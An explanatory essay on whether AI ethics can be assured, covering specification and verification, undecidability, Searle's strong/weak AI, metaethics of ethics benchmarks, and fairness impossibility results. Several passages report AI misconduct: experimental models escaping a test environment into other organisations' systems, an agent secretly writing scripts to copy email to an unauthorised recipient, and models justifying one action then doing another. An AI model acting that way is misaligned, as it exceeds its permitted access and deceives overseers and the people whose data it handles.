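# Can the ethics of AI systems be assured? General ("hard") AI, narrow ("weak") AI and the limits of verification

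## What would it mean to assure the ethics of an AI system, and what are hard and weak AI?

To assure the ethics of an AI system is to give people good grounds for believing that it will act within ethical limits, for example that it will not deceive its users, discriminate among them, or harm bystanders. Moral philosophers propose and dispute these limits, and computer scientists have studied since the 1930s what anyone can know in advance about a program's behaviour. The subject also matters to law, because legislators who want to require ethical AI need to know whether a developer could ever demonstrate compliance.

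Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, puts the question in legal terms. He asks whether a developer or regulator can use an effective procedure to determine in advance that a system, once in operation, will consistently produce output that conforms to an ethical norm. Brennan argues that no such procedure works for all AI systems, but concedes that one exists for some systems and some inputs.

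The question has become practical. Reuters, in *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), reported on 23 November that all major US banks deploy agentic AI in areas including payments and wealth management. Agentic AI is software that makes its own decisions, uses tools and works across several other systems to complete a task. Several of the banks were reducing their agents' access after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. A bank in that position would like to know how its agent will handle requests it has not yet received.

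Two imaginary systems illustrate the difficulty. The first is a program that only issues medication reminders. It stores a patient's schedule, shows a message when a dose is due, and repeats the message until the patient presses a button. It gives no advice and is not connected to the internet. The second is a general assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language and can write and run computer code. A patient could ask it for medication reminders too, and it might respond by writing a reminder program. The patient could also ask it whether doubling a dose is safe, or tell it to log in to the pharmacy's website and change the order. These are only examples, because nobody has a complete list of what the assistant does.

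### Specification, verification and validation

Checking conduct requires a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour exact enough to check the conduct against. "Remind patients responsibly" is too vague, but "Show the message for each dose within one minute of its scheduled time, and never show a message for a dose that is not on the schedule" is exact enough.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures what people wanted. The reminder program could pass verification but fail validation. If a doctor stops a drug on Tuesday and nobody updates the schedule, the program still sends the patient a reminder on Wednesday, as specified.

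*Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building verifiable ethical properties into the development of AI, treats non-discrimination as a hard constraint. Suppose one action uses a discriminatory criterion but spares someone a minor inconvenience, while another causes the inconvenience without discriminating. The software rules out the discriminatory action whenever there is an alternative without a hard violation, and it reports when no admissible action exists. A programmer can verify this logic. But the reasoning component works on labels such as "manipulate_person", and *Formal Raising* acknowledges that this component does not establish whether a label correctly describes a conversation in natural language. If another component fails to label a manipulative sentence, the sentence reaches the user even though the logic works correctly.

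For a general assistant, even choosing the rule takes some thought. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which one of the company's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The agent would have complied with a rule against sending private mail to outsiders but broken a rule against preparing to send it. Somebody has to choose between these rules before verification can begin, and that choice is an ethical judgement.

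### How strong an assurance can be

Once a specification exists, people can have more or less reason to believe that a system meets it. The table lists the claims from strongest to weakest.

| Strength of assurance | What it claims | Example for the reminder program |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for every case | The system meets its specification on every input, whatever its surroundings | No sequence of events whatever leads to a wrong message |
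| Proof under assumptions | The system meets its specification whenever certain stated conditions hold | No wrong message, provided the clock is right and the processor works |
| Bound on the failure rate | Failures are rarer than a stated figure, at a stated level of confidence | Fewer than 1 wrong message in 1,000, at 95% confidence |
| Detection after the fact | People will find out about a violation once it has happened | A log compares each message with the schedule and alerts a nurse |
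| Reasoned case from mixed evidence | The evidence as a whole supports a stated use | Partial proofs, test results and a trial with patients, plus the argument that connects them |

The top row is an ideal, because any proof about software assumes at least that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes. From here on, "guarantee" therefore has a slightly weaker meaning, which is a proof that a property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. The usefulness of such a proof depends on the assumptions. A proof about a general assistant that held only if users never typed anything misleading would be of very little use to a bank.

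Engineers often use another program, called a verifier, to prove that a system meets its specification. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Where safety is at stake, engineers usually insist on soundness and accept some incompleteness, so a rejection may mean only that the verifier could not prove that the system meets the specification.

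Testing can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If 3,000 independent trials, drawn at random from the real conditions of use, produce no failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The bound applies only to the conditions from which the trials were drawn. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), imagines a program he calls the Goodman agent, which compares dates using only the last two digits of the year and so treats dates after 2000 as earlier than those of the 1990s. A reminder program with that fault could have passed any number of tests on 1999 dates and then failed on New Year's Day. More tests on 1999 dates would not have exposed the fault, but trying to prove that the program worked for every date would have.

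Detection often relies on a runtime monitor, a program that watches another system as it acts and reports violations or, better, blocks them in time. For detection, institutions also need to keep the kind of records that one of Reuters' sources described at the banks: which systems an agent accessed, what it did there and whether a person approved. Detection is more useful when the damage can be undone. A nurse who learns about a missed reminder an hour late can probably still help, but a bank cannot get leaked customer records back.

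The last row is what safety engineers call an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It ranks lowest because it depends on human judgement, but it can include any of the other four, and a careful one may deserve more confidence than a proof that rests on a false assumption. It can also cover the system's surroundings, such as which passwords an agent can access and who can shut it down. In remarks quoted by Hindustan Times, Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, called for similarly broad "system-level assurance" that covers both the AI and the system around it.

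### Undecidable and intractable questions

Two kinds of obstacle can prevent a proof, and distinguishing them requires a few terms from computer science.

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person or machine can follow without judgement. A program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can run. Some properties of a program, such as its length, concern only its text. A semantic property depends on what the program does, not how its code is written, and nearly every property that matters ethically is semantic.

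A finite-state system has a finite number of possible conditions, or states, and rules for moving between them. Suppose the reminder program tracks the time of day to the minute and the status of ten medicines, each of which is not yet due, due or confirmed. With 1,440 minutes in a day, the program has 3¹⁰ × 1,440 states, or about 85 million. An ordinary computer can check all of them and confirm that none produces a wrong message.

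A question is intractable if an algorithm could answer it in principle, but the time or memory needed grows beyond any practical supply. With sixty medicines, the same program has roughly 6 × 10³¹ states, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about two million billion years. But a large number of states does not by itself make a question intractable. If the medicines have no effect on one another, the computer can check each separately, and the total falls to 259,200 states. The question becomes intractable when the parts interact and no such shortcut exists.

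A question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input, however fast the computer. The best-known example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Rice's theorem extends the result to semantic properties of programs in general. Undecidability always concerns a whole class of inputs, so individual cases can still be easy to settle. For example, a program that prints one word and stops clearly halts.

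Authors do not always distinguish "intractable" from "undecidable". Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, writes that moral reasoning is "computationally intractable" for certain machines because of the halting problem, but the standard term for what the halting problem shows is "undecidability". The difference matters for policy because better methods or a simpler design may make an intractable check feasible, while an undecidable question needs to be replaced with a narrower one.

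### Any system, every system, this system

"Can the ethics of AI be assured?" can mean several things. It can mean whether anyone can assure the ethics of at least one AI system, or whether a single method can do so for every system. A bank or regulator usually wants to know whether anyone can assure the ethics of the particular system awaiting approval.

Some AI systems can be assured even though no method can verify every system. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs satisfy a given non-trivial requirement. They also hold that infinitely many AI systems do provably satisfy such requirements, because a designer can build them from a finite set of operations already proved to be safe.

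Neither result settles the case of the bank's agent. If its makers had built it from proven parts, they could point to the proof. If they trained it on data and cannot say how it works inside, the theorem implies only that no single procedure would work on that agent and every other conceivable one, so a proof about this agent may still be possible. People arguing about AI ethics often move from a claim about all programs to a claim about one program, and a reader can catch most of these errors by checking which of the two is meant.

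### Strong, weak, hard and narrow

The labels for kinds of AI cause similar confusion, because two of them have changed meaning. The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong" and "weak" AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI was the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Neither term referred to how many tasks a machine could perform. Searle had no objection to weak AI and set out to refute strong AI.

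Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story never mentions it. Supporters of strong AI said that the program understood the story. Searle replied with a thought experiment in which he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching some symbols with others. By following the rules, he passes out answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

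Critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still know no Chinese. Not all his critics accepted this, but the dispute matters less for assurance than one might expect, because a proof about how a system behaves does not require settling whether it has a mind. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the question is about doubling a dose, the patient gets the same advice, and it does the same good or harm, whether or not the room understands Chinese.

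Later writers used the labels for breadth of ability. Mark Gubrud wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the phrase from about 2002. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations* (Hanssen and Nichele, 2019) uses "weak AI" as another name for narrow or applied AI, which learns to solve a specific task, and "strong AI" for a machine that can learn and perform any intellectual task. A machine without a mind that could do every office job would be strong AI for Hanssen and Nichele but not for Searle. Someone who says strong AI is impossible may therefore be denying that machines can be conscious or predicting a limit to their skills, and evidence for one claim gives little support to the other.

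"Hard AI" is a looser name for general AI and has no agreed definition. It is easy to confuse with "AI-hard", which computer scientists use informally for problems they think only a general AI could solve.

Current systems do not fit neatly into the categories of hard and weak AI. In 2019 Hanssen and Nichele classed all AI of that time and the near future as weak. That label no longer fits the breadth of the general-purpose models behind today's assistants, since the same model can draft a contract, debug software and explain a blood test. However, a model may do expert work on one task and fail at a similar one that looks easier, and people disagree about whether to call such models "artificial general intelligence". For assurance, a system's range probably matters more than its level of skill, because if an assistant gives medical advice, assurance has to cover that advice even when it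 is bad.

From here on, "general AI" means a system that can take on most kinds of cognitive task, including ones its makers did not foresee. Today's general-purpose assistants count, although their abilities are uneven. "Narrow AI" means a system built for one task or a fixed set of tasks, and the reminder program is the simplest example. Neither term implies anything about consciousness, and the definitions leave open whether the distinction matters for assurance.

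### Behaving ethically and being a moral agent

A system can behave ethically without being a moral agent, meaning something that understands right and wrong and can deserve blame. Moor drew up the standard classification of ethical agents in 2006 and restated it in later essays. The lowest category, ethical impact agents, covers anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a watch that helps its owner arrive on time for appointments. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, as when a cash machine checks the available funds and pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main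 example.

The reminder program is an implicit ethical agent if its designers did their job. The general assistant is harder to classify. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, requires only that an explicit agent have general principles or act as if it had them, and adds that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. An assistant that weighs a patient's privacy against a relative's worry, and gives reasons, at least appears to be explicit. Czyszczoń (2025) has asked whether the classification is still a useful guide for regulators in the context of European AI law.

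Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. Passamonti denies that explicit ethical machines are moral agents if they infer their principles from the bottom up, because they cannot reproduce human moral reasoning. Even if both are right, this may matter little for assurance. A cash machine, for example, pays out the correct sum whether or not it is an agent. Passamonti's argument does suggest that a machine that cannot reason as people do may go wrong in situations its training never covered, but people can investigate that prediction by studying how the machine behaves.

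Moor wanted to judge ethical competence by evidence, one area of decision at a time. Evaluators could compare a robot's decisions with human ones, or ask it to justify them. Because people disagree about ethics, he thought the justifications would be the better test. A robot whose reasons matched those of good human decision-makers would have established its competence inductively in that area. This method provides the lower grades of assurance. Its weakness with language models is that they can produce a persuasive justification on request and act differently the next time.

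He also distinguished the competence to make a decision from permission to make it. A robot might choose a person's next meal very well, and she could still reasonably prefer to choose it herself.

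## Can ethical conduct be stated precisely enough to check?

A specification for the medication reminder program takes a sentence or two. A general assistant needs ethical requirements that cover every kind of request. The obvious source is moral philosophy, where people have long disagreed.

### Theories, dilemmas and disputed words

Utilitarians consider an action right if it produces the greatest total well-being. Followers of Immanuel Kant believe people have duties whatever the consequences, including a duty never to use another person merely as a means. The two theories often recommend the same conduct, but they diverge in the trolley problems, thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot began in 1967. In one version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley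 is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would act in both cases, because one death is better than five, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push the person.

Peterson (2024) argues in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence* that an ethical dilemma has no unique solution, because by definition every option sacrifices some important value or principle. A specification that requires one answer therefore favors some values or principles over others, and people who disagree with that choice could reasonably deny that meeting the specification makes a system ethical.

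People who accept the same ethical theory can still disagree about how to interpret it. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, points out that Kantians disagree about whether respect for persons requires people's actual consent or only that they could consent. Utilitarians disagree about whether happiness means pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of objective goods.

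Simple rules have the same problem. "Don't kill innocent people" leaves open who is innocent, what counts as a person, and whether letting someone die is killing. "Harm" is just as hard to define. If an assistant accurately tells a patient that her illness is usually fatal, has it harmed her? A committee could rule on that case, but it would soon face another, such as a patient who had asked not to know.

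### The case against an ethics benchmark

AI researchers usually measure progress with a benchmark, which is a set of test questions and a method for scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can build one for ethics.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Players saw unavoidable car accidents and chose which outcome was more acceptable, for example whether to spare passengers or pedestrians, or the young or the elderly. A researcher could then score a self-driving car by how closely its choices match the players' average answers. But that score would measure agreement with the people who happened to play, and what they say they would choose does not establish what a car ought to choose. LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers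 design dilemmas to bring out tensions between theories, so using them as exam questions with correct answers misunderstands their purpose.

Their broader argument comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any are true. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Even if both are true, a system in the real world may face an unlimited variety of situations, and no dataset can include them all. A system that mishandles a rare situation on the road or in a hospital may kill people, whereas a chess program that mishandles an unfamiliar position can only lose a game.

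These premises do not show that a benchmark is impossible. If moral facts are in dispute, a benchmark rests on an unproven assumption, but the assumption could still be true. Rare situations are a problem for every test of a system in an open environment, including tests of whether a car can detect pedestrians, and engineers still learn a great deal from those tests. The argument does limit what a score can mean. A system that scores 95% on an ethics benchmark agrees with the people who wrote the answers on 95% of cases like the ones they included. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend saying "values" instead of "ethics" because it prompts people to ask whose values they are.

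A system can also score well on an ethics test and still make a terrible mistake. GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that derives ethical principles from examples, agreed with five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan replies that the questions were easy, such as what to do about a bale of hay in the driver's lane. He also argues that even 99% agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included something horrific.

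### Too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable

Designers might instead give a machine a moral principle to apply to each case. Arvan argues that they then face a trilemma, because all three ways of settling what the principle means cause problems.

If designers give an ethical principle one strict meaning, the machine will follow it even in cases where almost everyone would want an exception. Suppose they translate respect for persons into a rule against injuring anyone who is not already injuring someone else. A robot with that rule could not drag a person off a collapsing bridge if doing so would bruise them. The designers could add an exception for rescues, but people do not agree on a complete list of exceptions.

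If designers let the machine choose between meanings, it may choose one that horrifies them. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer with a rule against letting humans come to harm decides that the rule protects humanity as a whole and enslaves people for their own good. Designers could exclude that interpretation, but Arvan thinks temporary enslavement might be right if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Excluding it completely would again be too strict.

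Finally, the machine could learn what moral terms mean by observing people, but it may learn their vices too. In less than 24 hours, users taught a Microsoft chatbot to produce racist messages.

A film is weak evidence about real machines, and these examples show only that each method can go wrong. The trilemma is more convincing as a description of the choice a specification writer faces. A strict definition of "harm" is easy to check but will be wrong in some cases, while a flexible one may be right more often but gives a verifier little to check. Developers of today's assistants rely heavily on learning from human writing and from people's ratings of answers. Their systems behave much better than that chatbot did, but nobody has written down what they have learned to treat as "harm", so a verifier cannot compare it with the intended meaning.

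Arvan proposes that machines imagine different pasts and futures, as people do, and keep to a range of meanings that the moral community negotiates and revises. This might improve a machine's conduct, but that conduct would be hard to verify against a standard that is partly vague and always changing.

### What each view of morality implies

How much a specification can achieve depends partly on what morality is. The table lists four metaethical views that LaCroix and Luccioni discuss and what each implies for assurance.

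| View | What moral claims are | How a specification can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Reports of facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion | It can conflict with the moral facts, even if everyone approves it |
| Relativism | Claims that hold relative to a culture, group or person | It can misstate the standard of the group it is meant to represent |
| Non-cognitivism | Expressions of attitude, neither true nor false | It can fail to match the attitudes of the people who adopt it |
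| Error theory | Attempts to state moral facts, all of them false because there are none | It can fail to serve the purposes for which people adopted it |

Only a moral realist can say that a system met its specification perfectly and was still unethical regardless of what anyone thought. On the other views, assurance is relative to somebody's standard, and an honest certifier would name whose standard they used. A relativist could accept that the same assistant passes in one country and fails in another, and that neither assessment is mistaken.

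Peterson rejects relativism because people can criticise their own group's values, which he thinks requires a standpoint outside those values. A relativist might answer that people criticise some of their values by appealing to others, but Peterson considers this circular. He defends pluralism, the view that several incompatible positions can all be reasonable. Two people may reasonably weigh privacy and security differently, but giving either no weight would be unreasonable. A pluralist specification could therefore accept a range of answers and reject those outside it.

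In practice, the views differ less than the table suggests. Even if moral facts exist, there is no agreed way to find out what they are, so realists must also choose a written standard and defend it to people who disagree. On any of these views, words such as "harm" need interpreting, unforeseen situations arise, and requirements can conflict. People can also fail to write down what they mean, which has happened even in a very small system.

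### Checking a reasoner when the right answer is disputed

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a program for a smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. They gave it the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The program scored people's safety as +10 and having the lights on as −1, because lights consume electricity.

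During a fire at night, the program ruled out evacuation. People needed light to find their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety. Because the lights had a negative score, the doctrine forbade using them, even though the total score would have been +9. The researchers had not foreseen this, and for a time they could not agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights rather than part of the means of escape.

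Further verification is still needed after the people a system affects have approved its values in advance, although some designers propose that this approval should be enough. In the smart home example, the scores and rules looked sensible, and many people would have approved them without noticing the consequence.

Dennis and Fisher suggest checking two kinds of property, neither of which requires solving every dilemma. One is whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly. They tested a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They checked every possible ranking of two or three available tasks and found that whenever the robot chose a task that endangered itself, every alternative broke a higher law. This established that the program followed Asimov's order, but did not test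 whether that order is right.

The other kind of property tests whether the designers chose suitable rules, using specific scenarios. For example, the house should evacuate people in every fire, day or night. People can agree on that even if they disagree about double effect. In another test, an uncrewed aircraft had to make an emergency landing. Its rules ranked outcomes from worst to least bad as harm to people, harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. The researchers checked every combination of four landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

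Such checks can catch serious errors, but they cover only the scenarios somebody thought of. Like the logic in *Formal Raising*, they also depend on correct descriptions, so the aircraft would still land in an "empty" field if its cameras missed a child there.

### A test for the reasons behind an action

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose separating the moral part of a judgement from the factual part. They start with an action plan, which states what an agent will do and for what reasons. They then apply an ethical principle to the plan to derive a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. Researchers check whether it is true by studying the world, including people's beliefs and behaviour.

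One of their principles is generalisation. Agents must be able to believe that their reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Take software that controls an ambulance and uses the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the journey. The responsible agent, *a*, is the software's designer. Let S(*a*) mean that the siren and lights would get *a*'s ambulance to its destination sooner, and U(*a*) that *a* will have the ambulance use them. The plan is

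S(*a*) ⇒ₐ U(*a*)

where the arrow means that *a* regards the first statement as justifying the second. The test proposition is

◇ₐ P( ∀x (S(x) ⇒ₓ U(x)) ∧ S(*a*) ∧ U(*a*) )

The symbol ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for every agent x", and ∧ means "and". The formula means that *a* can rationally believe it is physically possible for every ambulance to follow this plan and for the siren to still save *a*'s ambulance time.

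The remaining question is how other drivers would react. If ambulances used their sirens on every trip, even to collect lunch, drivers might start ignoring them. The sirens would then save no time, so S(*a*) would be false. If surveys or observations indicate that most drivers would react this way, the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A plan that used the siren only in emergencies would be more likely to pass.

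This method makes moral assumptions explicit and gives researchers a factual question to investigate. A plan that fails is unethical if the principles are right. But Kim and colleagues do not claim that their three principles, which also cover maximising utility and respecting autonomy, are exhaustive, so a plan that passes may still be wrong for some other reason. The method also requires the part of a system that makes ethical decisions to use explicit rules, because it evaluates reasons and a neural network does not come with a list of them.

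The phrase "can rationally believe" is also open to dispute. Kim and colleagues give another example, in which a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. They conclude that the driver should brake, because failing to brake would interfere with the pedestrian's plans, whereas the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might avoid a crash, even if that is improbable. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so they do not compare the expected injuries. The same reasoning would apparently require braking even if the vehicle behind were a full minibus that was almost certain to crash.

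### Specifying only what is forbidden

A more modest specification would leave hard dilemmas open and list only what a system must never do. Peterson's account gives this approach some support, because he holds that dilemmas have bad answers even though they have no uniquely good one. The rule "Never send a patient's records to an address she has not approved" is exact enough to check against a log. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a relativist could all accept it for different reasons.

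But even this rule would stop an assistant from sending an unconscious patient's records to an emergency department. Adding an exception for emergencies would require someone to define an emergency. Prohibitions can also conflict, so the designers would need to rank them for cases such as when every available landing site puts something at risk.

A system can also obey most prohibitions by doing nothing. A smart home that ignored a fire would not break a rule against causing harm. Its designers could forbid it from allowing harm through inaction, but the computer in *I, Robot* used that very clause to justify enslaving people. A short list of prohibitions is therefore probably most useful where doing nothing is safe, as it often is when an assistant is about to send a file or make a payment.

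### Exact requirements that cannot all be met

Narrow AI avoids some of these problems because its designers know what kind of decision it will make and can often define their terms exactly. But even exact requirements can contradict one another.

COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that, because the two groups reoffended at different rates, ratings that were equally reliable for both would produce the difference ProPublica found.

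Her proof uses four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

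FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table gives an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
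| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups in two respects, yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group as in the second. If that rating adds a year to a sentence, such people in the first group serve about 55 days more on average than those in the second. A designer could equalise the false positive rates at 20% and keep the false negative rate at 20%, but then a high-risk rating would be right only 50% of the time in the second group, compared with 80% in the first.

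In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, it would follow from the identity that the false positive rate was about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions: within each group, a score should match the actual rate of reoffending (for example, 30% of people who score 30% should reoffend); reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups; and non-reoffenders should too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even approximately meeting them requires one of these to be approximately true. The result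 does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges as well as computers.

An imperfect tool therefore cannot meet a specification that includes all these conditions when base rates differ. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and better engineering won't remove that decision unless it makes prediction perfect. Once they have decided, an auditor can check the tool against its records with simple arithmetic, which nobody can do for a rule such as "treat people fairly". The records have their own validation problem, because they usually count new arrests, not new crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily, a tool can meet the chosen condition and still treat that group unfairly.

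### Ranking whole populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, finds a deeper conflict in decisions that affect how many people live and how well. These include decisions by narrow systems, such as a tool that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time. Many AI systems have an objective function, a formula that in effect ranks all outcomes from best to worst. Philosophers who study population ethics have proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain conditions that most people find compelling. One of the simplest proofs, by Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four:

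1. Some population in which everyone has an excellent life is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Call the excellent population A.
2. Making everyone in A slightly happier, and adding people whose lives are barely worth living, does not make things worse.
3. If the added group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good, even if everyone's life is only slightly better than the added people's lives were.
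4. Making everyone in that equal population slightly happier is an improvement, even if their lives are still barely worth living.

Steps 2 to 4 lead to a population that is better than A, but its members have lives barely worth living, so by the first condition A is at least as good. No ranking can contain both results. Eckersley notes that the same kind of theorem applies to the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments. Learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem, because any complete ranking that results must still break one of the conditions.

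His solution is to make the objective uncertain. A system could use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes undecided. In a cycle like this one, it must leave at least two comparisons undecided, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. The system could instead assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a cycle of n steps, that figure is 1/n.

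Uncertainty removes the contradiction, but only because the system no longer fully satisfies every condition. The system also needs a rule for what to do when it is unsure. Eckersley suggests it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next most likely by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. A verifier could check that a hospital's system follows this rule, but the person it asks would also have no complete ranking that satisfies all four conditions.

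## Could one procedure tell whether any AI system will behave ethically?

Suppose people have agreed on an exact rule, such as "Never send a patient's records to an address she has not approved." A regulator would then want a universal checker, a program that takes the code of any AI system and correctly outputs "complies" or "violates". Nobody can build one, for a reason that has little to do with ethics. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved a limit on what programs can determine about other programs.

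### The halting problem

Some programs finish running, or halt, and others run forever. It is often easy to tell which a program will do, but not always. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program halts.

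Someone who runs a program and waits will eventually see it halt if it does, but waiting can't show that it will run forever, as Englert, Siebert and Ziegler explain in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014). A program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next step or never stop.

A cleverer method might analyse the code instead of just running it. The standard proof that no method always works starts by assuming that one does:

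1. Suppose there is a program called Halts. It takes the code of any program, together with an input for that program, and always gives the right answer: "yes" if the program halts on that input and "no" if it runs forever.
2. A programmer uses Halts to write another program, called Contrary, which takes a program's code as its input. Contrary uses Halts to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. If the answer is "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", Contrary stops.
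3. The programmer runs Contrary on its own code. If Halts answers "yes", Contrary loops forever, so "yes" was wrong. If Halts answers "no", Contrary stops, so "no" was wrong.

Halts therefore gives a wrong answer about Contrary, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. A program can take its own code as input because code is text, and programmers routinely use programs that take other programs as input. The proof does not depend on how Halts works, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet and computers of any speed. Listing Contrary as an exception would not help, because any program that attempts the task fails on infinitely many cases.

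### From halting to ethics

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will harm humans. The same construction works for the rule about patients' records. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called Leak that does two things:

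1. Run T on I inside the computer, without sending anything out.
2. When T has finished, send a patient's records to an address she has not approved.

Leak breaks the rule if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets past step 1. Anyone could therefore find out whether T halts on I by writing Leak and submitting it to the universal checker. "Violates" would mean that T halts, and "complies" would mean that it runs forever. The checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

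The proof works for any rule that meets two conditions: step 1 must not break it, which is why T runs in isolation, and the computer must be able to break it in step 2. If step 2 instead insulted a user or printed the letter Q, the same proof would show that no algorithm can always predict whether a computer will do so. Moral philosophers therefore could not remove the obstacle by agreeing on a better theory, and the result is not evidence that ethics is especially hard for computers.

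It also leaves room for less ambitious checkers, including sound verifiers. Another kind can run a system on more and more inputs for longer and longer, which would eventually expose any violation of the records rule but could never confirm that there are none. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people must accept a small but positive error rate when they judge whether a machine is harmful. A sound verifier would make only one kind of error, rejecting harmless systems.

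### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. If a property of programs is semantic and non-trivial, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

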